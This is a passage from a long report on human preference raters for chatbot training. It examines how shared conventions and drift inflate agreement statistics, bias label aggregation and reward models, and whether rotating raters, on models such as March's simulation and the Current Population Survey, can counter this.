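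By this measure, the median rater contradicted herself on 56.4% of her own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. But only 136 of the 683 PRISM pairs conflicted, or about 20%. If half the raters conflicted on at least 56.4% of their pairs, those raters had at most 241 pairs between them. So the PRISM median seems to depend on raters who had few pairs each, and 20% is probably a better guide to how often a repeated judgement changes.

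Some individual scores still varied widely. One person saw the chatbot answer "Hello" with the same friendly greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, once at 87 and once at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first person had no real preference to report. The second may have found the answer fair one day and evasive the next.

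In PluriHarms, the wording of a prompt could greatly change its harm rating. One rater gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a near-identical request in more technical language. For pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the differences in rating were larger than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points lower for harm on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so the errors didn't simply cancel out. The scale itself could explain part of the link, since a rater who gives nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Even so, a developer who drops inconsistent raters should expect the remaining ratings to be stricter as well as more consistent.

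This is individual instability, and it usually works against agreement. A rater whose scores for the same greeting range from 10 to 100 can't match her colleagues for long. But instability may also make convergence easier, because someone with no settled view of a greeting has little reason to resist a colleague's. Suppose a message in the chat channel says that plain greetings get 70, and she starts scoring every greeting 70. She is now consistent with herself and with the rest of the pool, so she passes both a repeat test and an agreement test, but the developer has learned nothing about which greeting people prefer. This is a guess about how instability and convergence might combine, since Ghafouri and colleagues didn't study contact between raters.

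Lapses of attention are another kind of instability. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, reanalyzed CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. The workers averaged 94.9% accuracy, but 18 of them were more than ten percentage points less accurate on their second hundred pictures than on their first. Half of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

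Eighteen is only 0.7% of the 2,571 workers, though probably more than luck would produce. If every worker had a constant 95% chance of being right, we would expect one or two falls of that size. The individual records also look different. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures before their accuracy collapsed. Another briefly dropped to around 15% accuracy and then recovered completely. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the pictures hadn't become harder.

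Nothing here suggests a shared convention. The declines came at different points and took different forms. Judging whether a picture shows a cat also depends much less on taste than judging whether an answer is too long. The sessions were short, so CIFAR-10H can't show what happens to a pool over three months.

Tiredness can still shift a whole group's judgments in the same direction. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. If preference raters tire in the same way, an entire shift could become harsher by lunchtime without the raters influencing one another. In that case, changing the schedule would help more than replacing the raters, since new raters would be just as tired by noon.

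### Standards that held

Some observers don't drift noticeably. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* (Nicklin, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a system for recording every touch of the ball in elite volleyball matches. Over nine months, the main coder re-coded one match from each four-week block after a break of at least a week. A second coder independently coded nine matches in twelve weeks. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

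The main coder was consistent on most categories, and agreement between the two coders barely changed. For the type of action within each skill, agreement was 0.78 in the first three matches and 0.76 in the last three. Nicklin and colleagues concluded that people can use the system reliably over a long period.

The task probably helped, because whether a player served or blocked is much easier to settle than whether a paragraph sounds friendly, and official match forms identified the players' positions. Both coders had at least ten years' experience in high-level volleyball, and the second had thirteen hours of training with the first. They also worked separately, so they had less opportunity to agree on new rules while coding.

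The two coders agreed least on the type of set and the type of spike, scoring only 0.51 and 0.49. The main coder agreed more closely with their own earlier coding, at 0.70 and 0.73, so they seem to have had a fairly steady personal standard for these categories that the second coder didn't share. The study's table of definitions describes each point on the scales for how well a player performed a skill, but it only names the types of spike, such as "swipe" and "tip", so the coders may have interpreted them differently. Better descriptions might have helped, though agreement on the quality scales, which had them, still reached only 0.65.

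The design would also have missed slow drift. Each re-coded match was only a few weeks old, so each comparison could detect only a few weeks of change. If the coder had become slightly stricter every month, all nine comparisons might have shown little change even though the standard in the ninth month was much stricter than in the first. Re-coding a first-month match at the end would have been a better test.

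A trial in Jamaican preschools had more observers and also found little change in agreement. In *Effect of transporting an evidence-based, violence prevention intervention to Jamaican preschools*, researchers watched teachers and children in five-minute stretches and measured agreement with a correlation that has a maximum of 1. Before each of the three rounds of data collection, observers practised alongside their trainer until they had at least 20 observations to compare. Median agreement in practice was 0.89, 0.92 and 0.89. During data collection, the team checked 10–15% of observations, and median agreement was 0.90.

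Agreement didn't fall after training, whereas it had fallen for Taplin and Reid's students. The most encouraging explanation is that regular practice with the trainer worked as booster training. But an observer would almost certainly notice a second person coding the same classroom, so these figures may be closer to the students' scores on announced check days than on ordinary days. The trainer was also part of the comparison, so if the trainer and the observers had all become more lenient about shouting, for example, their agreement would have stayed near 0.90.

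## Why can high agreement hide the problem?

Agreement compares raters with each other, so a mistake they all make counts as agreement. Mitchell (1979), in *Interobserver Agreement, Reliability, and Generalizability of Data Collected in Observational Studies*, imagines two observers timing how long a teacher attends to a child. If one observer's watch runs slow, their recorded times will rarely match. But if both watches run equally slow, the observers will agree perfectly and every duration they record will be wrong.

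Mitchell uses "accuracy" differently, to mean a match with a correct record that someone prepared in advance. *Behavioral Measurement as Centerpiece*, on measurement in behaviour analysis, denies that agreement between observers can establish accuracy. The same problem arises when managers appraise nurses. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes independent raters in nursing homes whose scores matched but clustered at the lenient end, so they may have agreed because they shared a bias.

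Leniency alone wouldn't do much harm to preference labels, because a rater who is equally generous to both answers still picks the same winner. Conventions matter when they favour some answers over others, as a preference for bullet points does.

### Quality, convention and individual reading

A simple model shows how much harm such a convention can do. Write the score that rater $j$ gives to answer $i$ as

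$$x_{ij} = q_i + c_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the answer's true quality, $c_i$ is whatever the pool's convention adds or takes away, and $e_{ij}$ is the rater's individual reading, which includes her own taste, her mood and her slips. Only the last part differs from rater to rater. If the three parts are unrelated, and $Q$, $C$ and $E$ are their variances, the correlation between two raters' scores is the shared part of the variance:

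$$\text{agreement} = \frac{Q + C}{Q + C + E}$$

Suppose that quality and individual readings each have a variance of 1 and the pool has no convention yet. Agreement is 0.50. The raters then talk to each other for a few months, and half of the individual variance becomes shared, so $C$ and $E$ are both 0.5. Agreement rises to 0.75. (These numbers are an illustration, not measurements from a real pool.)

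A pool could also reach 0.75 by learning the guideline. In that case no convention forms, and the individual variance falls to a third. The table compares the two pools.

| | At the start | After learning | After a convention forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One rater's correlation with quality | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Ten-rater average's correlation with quality | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

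You can't tell the two pools apart by their agreement scores. In the pool with the convention, each rater is exactly as good as she was at the start, so following one person's work wouldn't reveal the problem either. The average of their ratings is worse, though, because a shared quirk doesn't cancel out over ten raters the way individual quirks mostly do. Even a thousand of these raters would only get the average to 0.82, which two raters could have reached at the start.

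Mitchell gives the classical formula for reliability as true variance divided by the sum of true variance and error variance. But when the formula is applied to two raters from the same pool, any habit they share counts as true variance.

In her example, the same amount of error gives a reliability of 0.80 if the true variance is 40, so reliability depends on the material as well as on the observers. This matters for chatbots because their answers may become more alike in quality as the models improve. Suppose the variance of quality in the converged pool falls from 1 to 0.25. Agreement falls only from 0.75 to 0.60, but the correlation between the ten-rater average and quality falls from 0.80 to 0.56. A convention influences ratings most when the answers differ little in other ways.

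The model assumes that the convention is unrelated to quality. If users like bullets, part of $c_i$ belongs in $q_i$ and the damage is smaller. The model also assumes that there is a true quality to measure, but whether there is depends on the raters' role. Coyne calls the alternatives to the "extension" design "evidence" and "authority". Raters who supply evidence about some fact can all be wrong about it. If raters instead have the authority to decide what a good answer is, it's harder to call their shared taste an error, though forty contractors who picked up that taste in a chat channel have a weak claim to speak for the public.

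### Would a different statistic help?

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language data, gives the usual interpretation that high agreement suggests clear guidelines and reproducible judgements, while low agreement suggests vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task. This is reasonable, but a shared convention also makes judgements reproducible, at least within the pool. Wildman's students, for example, matched their partners better than they matched strangers.

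Choosing a better statistic can reveal differences between raters, but not a habit they all share. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) had three raters score the same outputs, and the correlations between them were 0.17 or 0.18, which looked like low but positive agreement. But one rater's average score was 2.86 and another's was 4.35, and differences of that kind don't affect correlation. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts them as disagreement, was 0.014, almost exactly what chance would produce.

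Correcting for chance doesn't remove a convention's effect on agreement either. In the earlier example, raters who each pick bullets nine times in ten agree 82% of the time. The label only records "A" or "B", and if the bulleted answer is A half the time, chance alone predicts 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, so it comes to 0.32/0.50, or 0.64. Before the convention formed, kappa was zero. Mitchell made the general point in 1979 that the corrected statistics are mathematically better but still deal with only one source of error, disagreement between observers.

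Agreement on real preference data is often much lower than 0.64. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a weighted kappa of 0.27 for one dataset and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked how raters read the answers before choosing, found an alpha of 0.25.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) itself reports a kappa of 0.71 for helpfulness, which isn't directly comparable with the 0.39 for preferences between pairs of answers. The team reached 0.71 after about half of all the annotations had been removed. Up to five raters scored each sample, and the team kept only the three annotations that agreed most. The vendor also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with the others. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also kept the three closest annotations for each task.

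If five raters chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three closest votes would produce 100% agreement from random choices. The effect should be weaker in HelpSteer2 because its raters used a scale, and because at least two people reviewed each annotation and presumably caught some real mistakes. Still, when a team selects labels for agreement, the agreement among those labels is poor evidence of their quality.

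### Gold items and adjudicators

Gold items, which compare a rater with a set answer instead of with her colleagues, can solve this problem only if the set answer is right. Suppose that senior members of the pool write ten gold items, and three of them depend on the pool's unwritten convention about when to use bullets or prose. A rater who knows the convention scores 90% across all ten. A newcomer who follows the guideline is just as accurate on the other seven, but she gets the three formatting items right only half the time, so she scores 78%. If the pass mark is 80%, she fails because she doesn't know the convention.

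*Play Favorites* (2025), which measures whether AI judges favour their own outputs, used a better check. A separate team with more expertise and training labelled 210 of the items. The ordinary raters matched that team 91% of the time on average, which the paper treats as a sign that both groups understood the guidelines equally well. That interpretation is reasonable if the two groups learned the guidelines separately, but if one trainer taught both, the trainer's unwritten preferences would also have raised the agreement rate.

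Gold items with factual answers avoid this problem, and almost any gold item will catch someone who clicks at random. But we can learn very little about how raters judge tone from an item about the boiling point of water.

Adjudication is also weak because only disputed items reach the adjudicator. Suppose three raters judge each pair and send any pair they disagree on to a senior colleague. She sees 75% of the pairs that differ only in format when each rater picks bullets over prose half the time, but only 14% when each picks bullets 95% of the time. Even an adjudicator who applied the guideline perfectly would have fewer chances to notice the pool's habit as it spread. A veteran who shares the habit will probably settle the remaining disputes in favour of bullets.

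### Dawid and Skene's circle

A developer can also replace simple voting with a statistical model that gives more weight to better raters. Dawid and Skene introduced the classic one in 1979 to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls it one of the most influential models in crowdsourcing. The model gives each rater a "confusion matrix", a table of how often that rater chooses each label when a given label is true.

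Nobody knows the true labels, so the method has to estimate them as well. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes two steps that repeat in turn. The first infers the labels from the raters' estimated reliability, and the second re-estimates their reliability from those labels. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) notes that the finished model amounts to a weighted vote.

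Judging raters by how often they agree with each other works well if they make separate mistakes, because a rater who often matches the others is probably right. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states the key assumption that raters' answers are independent of each other given the true label. A shared convention breaks this assumption because it can lead raters to make the same mistakes.

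Suppose ten raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 80 of the pairs, one answer is plainly better, and each rater picks it 90% of the time. The other 20 pairs differ only in format. Seven raters always pick bullets on these and three always pick prose. If the method starts from a majority vote, bullets win all 20. The seven then appear 92% accurate and the three 72%, although all ten are equally good at spotting the better answer.

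The model weights each rater by the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right, so these figures give weights of about 2.4 for each of the seven and 0.9 for each of the three. A 7–3 vote for bullets becomes roughly 17–3. The next round of estimates gives the same result, and the model ends up with more confidence in bullets than a plain vote would give. If the guideline asks for prose, the model has given less weight to the only three raters who follow the guideline.

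Medical statisticians have run into the same difficulty when using models from the same family to judge diagnostic tests where no perfect test exists. Two tests that detect the same biomarker may well be wrong about the same patients. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, ignoring these shared errors can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy.

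More elaborate models allow for correlated errors between tests, and Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) evaluated one kind on simulated data in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. But the analyst usually has to decide which tests depend on each other and how, and *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes that this choice also matters. A medical researcher may know that two tests use the same biomarker, but a developer may not know that a convention exists. If the whole pool shares the convention, the labels contain only the sum $q_i + c_i$, and no reweighting can separate the two terms without information from outside the pool.

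### How many raters are there really?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out what shared influences could do to a large workforce. They have stress in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for a convention. They borrow the design effect from survey statistics:

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters in a cluster, such as one vendor's team, and $\rho$ measures how similar the judgements within a cluster are, beyond the similarity the items themselves explain. Dividing the total number of raters by $D$ gives the equivalent number of independent raters.

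In their example, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, each rater supplies one label, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The loss is surprisingly large for such a low correlation because each rater's label is slightly correlated with those of 199 others, and the effects add up. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the equivalent number falls to about 25.

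Nobody has measured $\rho$ for preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values to illustrate the formula, so the 48 isn't an estimate of any real workforce.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured correlated errors in a panel of AI judges by giving nine models the same items with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models saw a contradiction where there wasn't one, a shared habit much like a convention.

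The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) chose between pairs of answers, which is closer to a preference rater's job. Their errors correlated at 0.21 on average, and even a unanimous verdict provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Using different model families or prompt styles didn't eliminate the shared errors.

These judges are programs that didn't discuss their work in a chat channel, so their correlations can't be used to estimate $\rho$ among people. But because the right answers were known, it was possible to count how often all the judges agreed and were wrong, which usually can't be done with a preference pool.

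### From three points to a habit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish correlation between raters' judgements from bias. Suppose raters would normally split evenly between two answers, but in a fifth of the labels something shifts them 15 percentage points towards the first answer. The average share choosing that answer rises from 0.50 to 0.53, whether or not the raters' judgements are correlated.

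Correlation between raters makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 independent raters, the margin of error around 53% is about 3 points either way. If correlation makes those raters worth only 48 independent ones, the margin is about 14 points, and a 3-point shift would be too small to detect. Hiring more raters narrows the margin but leaves the estimate around 53%, so the developer becomes more certain of the wrong figure.

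A convention can make the average either imprecise or biased. If a developer uses ten pools that don't talk to each other, some may come to prefer bullets and others prose. These habits roughly cancel, so the main effect is a loss of precision, which more pools would restore. If the developer has only one pool, or one vendor trains all ten, the habits don't cancel and the average is biased.

Under the reward formula from InstructGPT, a move from 0.50 to 0.53 widens the gap between the two answers' scores by about 0.12. That's small, but reinforcement learning can magnify it. This stage usually includes a penalty for moving the chatbot too far from the version it started as. If the strength of the penalty is $\lambda$, then at the ideal end point of this training, a widening of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

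$$\exp(\Delta r/\lambda)$$

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't give a value for $\lambda$, but a smaller value means a weaker penalty and more magnification. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of 3.3, so a chatbot that would otherwise have given the two answers equally often would give the favoured one 77% of the time. If $\lambda$ were 0.05, it would do so 92% of the time.

Real training may stop well short of the ideal end point, and a reward model fitted to thousands of pairs won't reproduce every small shift. Every input here is also an assumption, including the share of affected labels and the size of the shift. The general worry does have some experimental support. In synthetic experiments from 2023 by Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite, a model's score on the learned reward kept rising after its score from a larger, more trusted reward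 model had begun to fall.

The usual test of a reward model wouldn't catch the problem. Developers check whether the model predicts preference labels that they held out of training, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those labels come from the same group of raters, they contain the same bias. The test can even lead developers to choose the worse model. Suppose the raters pick the bulleted response 95% of the time when two responses have identical content. A reward model that has learned this preference matches 95% of the held-out labels on those pairs, while one that ignores formatting matches about 50%.

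## How is a rotation schedule meant to work?

Rotation should weaken a convention by replacing raters who have picked it up with raters who haven't. How well this works depends mostly on how much of the convention the newcomers learn when they arrive. Public accounts of preference labelling don't describe a working schedule, so the best guides are simple arithmetic, a 1991 simulation of an organisation, and a US government survey that has rotated its respondents since 1953.

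### People, partners, tasks and adjudicators

A developer can rotate a pool's membership by replacing some raters with recruits. This is the only kind of rotation that brings in people who have had no contact with the pool.

The developer can also keep the same raters and change who works with whom. This makes most sense if the teams have different habits. If one team favours bullets and another favours prose, swapping members puts raters alongside people who don't share their habit, and both habits may weaken. If both teams favour bullets, the swap won't change the raters' overall preference for them. Reassignment can therefore make teams more alike without bringing any of them closer to the guideline.

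Rotating tasks means moving a rater from one kind of work to another, such as from summaries to medical questions. This could interrupt a habit specific to one kind of task, such as accepting responses that exceed a 200-word limit, but a rater who prefers bullet points in general would still prefer them on the new task.

Finally, the developer can rotate the adjudicators. Raters who face the same adjudicator for a year can learn her preferences, as Romanczyk's observers did with their checkers. Changing adjudicators every month would make that harder, but it would also produce inconsistent rulings unless the adjudicators interpret the guideline the same way.

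A schedule has four main settings that control who is in the pool. The replacement rate, $r$, is the share of the pool that the developer replaces in each period. The tenure cap is the longest time a rater may stay. Overlap is the share of raters who work in both of two given periods, such as this month and last month. The fourth setting, which applies only if former raters may return, is how long they must stay away first.

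### Replacing four raters a month

Suppose a developer replaces four randomly chosen raters in a pool of 40 every month. At that 10% replacement rate, a rater stays for ten months on average (1 divided by 0.1), but some stay much longer. A rater has a 90% chance of remaining after each replacement and a 28% chance of remaining after twelve in a row ($0.9^{12}$). About 11 of the original 40 will still be there after a year, and about three after two years. Even three could keep a convention going if they are the people who answer questions in the chat channel.

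The developer could instead replace the four longest-serving raters each month, which caps tenure at ten months. Or it could replace all 40 raters at once every ten months. The average stay is the same under all three schedules, but the resulting pools are quite different.

| | Four at random each month | Four longest-serving each month | All 40 every ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
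| Overlap with the previous month | 90% | 90% | 100%, but none at a changeover |
| Original raters left after a year | 28% | none | none |
| Average time served, just after the monthly replacement | 9 months | 4.5 months | 0 to 9 months |

Ordinary turnover can replace raters at the same rate as a rotation schedule but renew much less of the pool. If the four newest raters in a pool of 40 quit every month, the developer replaces 10% of the pool each time, but the other 36 never change. A developer checking whether turnover already achieves what rotation would needs to know who leaves as well as how many.

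### How much do newcomers pick up?

A simple algebraic model shows how replacement and learning work against each other. The model is an illustration made for this report, and nobody has fitted it to data from real raters.

Let $c$ be the average strength of one convention in the pool, such as a preference for bullets, measured in the same units as the reward model's scores. At $c = 0$, a rater is indifferent between bullets and prose with the same content, and at $c = 1$ she picks bullets about 73% of the time. Each month, contact between raters adds a small amount of drift, $d$, and the developer replaces a share $r$ of the pool. Each newcomer takes on a share $s$ of the existing convention while joining.

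After the replacement, a share $1-r$ of the pool still holds the convention at strength $c$, and the newcomers hold it at strength $sc$. The average is $(1-r)c + rsc$, which simplifies to $[1-r(1-s)]c$. Adding the month's drift gives

$$c_{\text{next}} = [1-r(1-s)]\,c + d$$

The convention stops growing when the amount that rotation removes each month, $r(1-s)c$, equals the amount that drift adds. That happens at

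$$c = \frac{d}{r(1-s)}$$

The table assumes a replacement rate of 10%, a monthly drift of 0.1, and no convention at the start. The last column shows what a rater who holds the convention at its final strength would choose.

| Share that newcomers absorb | Strength after a year | Final strength | How often she picks bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 2 | 88% |
| 80% | 1.08 | 5 | 99% |
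| All of it | 1.20 | no limit | approaches 100% |

If newcomers absorb all of the convention, rotation has no effect, and the convention grows as it would in a fixed pool. If they absorb 80% of it, replacing 10% of the pool each month works only as well as replacing 2% with people who absorb none of it.

This suggests that a developer should often worry less about the replacement rate and more about newcomers' first weeks. Reducing absorption from 80% to 60% would halve the final strength, from 5 to 2.5. Replacing eight raters a month instead of four would have the same effect, but having newcomers start alone, as Sherif's results suggest, is probably cheaper.

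Rotation also works slowly. With 80% absorption, the convention reaches 1.08 after a year, compared with 1.20 in a pool that never changes, a difference few developers would notice. On a six-week contract of the kind Lambert describes, monthly rotation would have almost no time to take effect. Rotation is also slow to remove an old convention. If drift stopped, the convention would take about seven months to lose half its strength with no absorption, and almost three years with 80% absorption.

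Replacing all the raters at once looks better in this model. If the new pool has no contact with the old one, the convention grows from 0 to 1 over ten months and then starts again from 0. But the new pool may develop the opposite habit, which would abruptly change the standard behind the labels. And if the new raters inherit the old adjudicator and chat history, the convention won't really start from 0.

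The model assumes that newcomers take on the convention only once, when they join. Real newcomers would keep learning from their colleagues, which would make rotation weaker than the table suggests. They might also change the veterans' minds, which would make it stronger. Absorption probably depends on the replacement rate as well, since a newcomer who joins with 19 others has fewer veterans to copy. The model also keeps drift constant, but drift would have to slow once nearly everyone picks bullets, so a final strength of 5 is only a sign that rotation has nearly failed.

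The model also doesn't distinguish habits worth keeping from other habits. In the sourdough example, the raters learned to look things up before choosing. If nobody wrote that into the guideline, newcomers would have to learn it from their colleagues, and rotation would weaken it at the same rate as the preference for bullet points.

### March's simulated organisation

Newcomers sometimes know things that veterans don't, so turnover can add knowledge as well as remove bad habits. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a computer simulation to find out when turnover makes an organisation better informed.

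The simulated world has 30 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1. Each of 50 people starts with a random belief about every fact, which may be right, wrong or blank. The organisation also has a "code", a set of official beliefs that starts out entirely blank. The simulation then repeats two steps:

1. Wherever the code has a view that differs from a person's, the person adopts the code's view with probability $p_1$. March calls this socialisation.
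2. The code shifts towards the majority view among the people who are right about more facts than it is. The shift is more likely when the majority is large and when a second setting, $p_2$, is high.

Nobody in the simulation can check the facts, and people influence each other only through the code. March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings.

If the membership never changes, everyone ends up sharing the beliefs in the code, including the false ones, and those beliefs then stop changing. Adopting the code quickly makes people better informed in the short run, but this fast socialisation leads to worse final beliefs than slow socialisation, because the code can improve only while some people still disagree with it.

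March then gave each person a fixed chance of leaving in each period and replaced those who left with people whose beliefs were random. Average individual knowledge fell sharply, because recruits knew less than the people they replaced. After 20 periods, turnover had made the code worse if people adopted it slowly, but moderate turnover had made it better if they adopted it quickly ($p_1 = 0.9$). A few recruits happened to be right where the code was wrong, and their views could enter the code before they gave them up.

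In March's simulation, turnover mattered most when the facts kept changing. Each fact had a 2% chance of flipping in every period, over about 100 periods. With a fixed membership, the code improved at first and then declined until it was no better than guessing, because everyone agreed and nobody had a reason to change. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout. A rater pool could face a similar problem when the chatbot changes. A shared rule about padding that suited last year's wordy model may be too harsh for this year's, and raters who never saw the old model may be the first to disagree with the rule.

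The closest thing to March's code in a rater pool is the written guideline, along with whatever the trainers teach. March's simulation can identify the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Developers can do this for factual questions, but for tone they usually can't tell whether a newcomer who disagrees with the pool has noticed a mistake or just has different taste.

The guideline also improves only if someone edits it. A developer who rotates raters but never studies where the newcomers disagree would get the drawback March identified, a less experienced workforce, and little of the benefit. The best time to study those disagreements is a newcomer's first few weeks, before she has learned what everyone else chooses.

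March warns that the benefit would shrink if the organisation recruited people who already agreed with its code. A developer does something similar when it admits only candidates who match gold items that the existing pool wrote. March also expects people to seek tenure for themselves and restrict it for others, because an individual benefits from staying while the organisation keeps replacing everyone else. Senior raters who help design a rotation schedule may well exempt themselves for this reason.

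People in March's simulation learn only from the code, so it has no equivalent of a chat channel. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let people learn directly from each other and gave them knowledge that nobody can write down. Both changes bring the simulation closer to a rater pool, and they report that their results qualify March's conclusions as well as extending them. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* added other features of real organisations and again found that a little turnover helps and partly makes up for fast socialisation. This agreement with March is encouraging, but the simulation in *Revisited* builds on his and so shares many of its assumptions, and neither involves real workers.

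### Four months in, eight months out

The US government's Current Population Survey, which produces the official unemployment rate, has used the same rotation pattern since July 1953. The survey covers about 60,000 eligible homes a month. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey*, interviewers question a household for four months in a row, leave it alone for eight, return for another four and then drop it permanently.

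The homes form eight equal rotation groups, each a representative sample of the country. In any month, one group is having its first interview, another its second, and so on up to the eighth. According to the *Current Population Survey* chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, 75% of the sample is the same from one month to the next and 50% is the same as a year earlier.

The overlap makes changes easier to measure. If the survey questioned entirely new people every month, a rise in unemployment might only mean that the new sample contained more unemployed people. Similarly, if a chatbot's ratings improve after a developer replaces the whole pool, the chatbot may be better or the new raters may be more generous.

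Randomly replacing 10% a month gives an overlap of 90% from month to month but only 28% from year to year. The survey changes more of its sample each month but overlaps more with the previous year's, because half of its households are on their second visit.

A pool of 40 raters could copy the schedule with eight groups of five. Each month, five recruits would start, five raters would return from their break, five would begin a break and five would leave for good. Another 40 would be on a break at any time, so the developer would need 80 raters in total. Many contractors would find other work during eight months without pay, so the developer would probably have to recruit more people than planned. The break also might not erase a convention. Sherif's students kept their group's standard when they judged alone, but they hadn't had an eight-month break.

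The schedule also lets a survey change its methods gradually. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began phasing in a new sample in April 2025, one rotation group per month, and planned to finish in July 2026. A developer could switch to a new vendor in the same way. Raters from both vendors would judge the same kind of material for several months, so the developer could compare their labels before the old vendor's raters left.

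The survey rotates respondents who live in different homes and never meet. Unlike raters, they can't pass a convention to each other, so the survey provides no evidence about $s$, the number that mostly determines whether rotation works. It does provide evidence about whether people answer differently the longer they take part.

### 7.5% or 6.1%?

The unemployment rate differs between rotation groups, even though each is a representative sample and should give about the same rate. *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2014) reports that in the first half of 2014 the rate was 7.5% among households having their first interview and 6.1% among those having their last. The official figure was 6.5%. The gap had grown since the late 1970s, when the average rates were 7.3% and 6.8%.

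The difference arises because fewer jobless people say they are looking for work in later interviews. Someone without a job who isn't looking counts as outside the labour force, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate.

One possible explanation is panel conditioning, in which taking part in a survey changes people's answers. A respondent may have learned that saying yes leads to more questions, or may not want to admit for the fifth time that she is still looking for work. The other main explanation is that unemployed people may be more likely to stop responding. Later groups would then contain fewer of them, and the measured unemployment rate would fall even if nobody changed an answer.

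Krueger and colleagues found more support for the second explanation, at least for the growth in the gap. Both nonresponse and the gap between rotation groups jumped when the government redesigned the survey in 1994, and higher nonresponse could account for up to 45% of the jump in the gap. The gap also grew less among people who completed all eight interviews than among people who missed some. It still grew among those who completed all eight, which suggests that the redesign changed how people answered as well as who answered.

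They also looked at people who had only just become unemployed. Some had held a job at the previous interview, so the interviewer hadn't asked them about job hunting then. The gap appeared among the newly unemployed too, so boredom with those questions is unlikely to be the main cause. Canada's labour force survey, which also interviews the same households repeatedly, showed no such gap, and the gap in Britain's was less than half the size of the American one. Repeated questioning doesn't necessarily change the results, then, and researchers still disagree about how much it does in the American survey.

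Nonresponse may matter even more now. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), response rates fell from the low-90% range to the upper-60% range over the previous 15 years.

This problem also affects rater pools, because raters leave. Suppose a developer finds that raters who have stayed for a year choose bullets more often than new raters do. They may have picked up the habit from their colleagues, or the raters who preferred prose may have left, perhaps because the manager dismissed them for low agreement. The developer could distinguish these explanations by following the same people over time, as Krueger and colleagues did with the households that completed every interview.

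Experience can also improve answers. *Panel Conditioning in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey* tested whether people learn to hide purchases to avoid the follow-up questions that come with each one they report. Among 10,416 people who completed four rounds, answer quality didn't decline and tended to be higher in later rounds. A strict tenure cap would have removed some of the survey's best respondents. The same could be true of raters, though judging a chatbot's tone is a different skill from remembering purchases.

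The spacing of the work probably matters too. NORC (2023), an American survey organisation, cites earlier research in which conditioning was stronger when surveys were frequent and close together. A household in the Current Population Survey answers questions eight times in sixteen months. A full-time rater may judge more than eight items in a morning, so survey results could easily understate how much a rater changes with experience.

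Even a clear difference between newcomers and veterans wouldn't tell a developer whom to trust. Krueger and colleagues had no true unemployment rate to compare with the eight groups' rates, so they checked how closely each group's rate tracked the number of people claiming unemployment insurance and the share of industrial capacity in use. The earlier groups seemed to do somewhat better. But when the researchers gave those groups more weight, the resulting rate fit standard relationships with prices, wages and economic growth no better than the official rate did.

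## Can a convention outlive the people who started it?

A convention can outlive the people who started it in laboratory experiments. Psychologists instructed some members of a small group to follow a false standard, then replaced the members one at a time. Traces of the standard remained several replacements after the last instructed member left. How long it lasts seems to depend on how reasonable it looks to newcomers. The experiments also give rough figures for transmission, the share of a convention that a newcomer adopts. The participants were mostly students judging a point of light or playing simple games, so these figures may not hold for working raters.

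### Jacobs and Campbell's confederates

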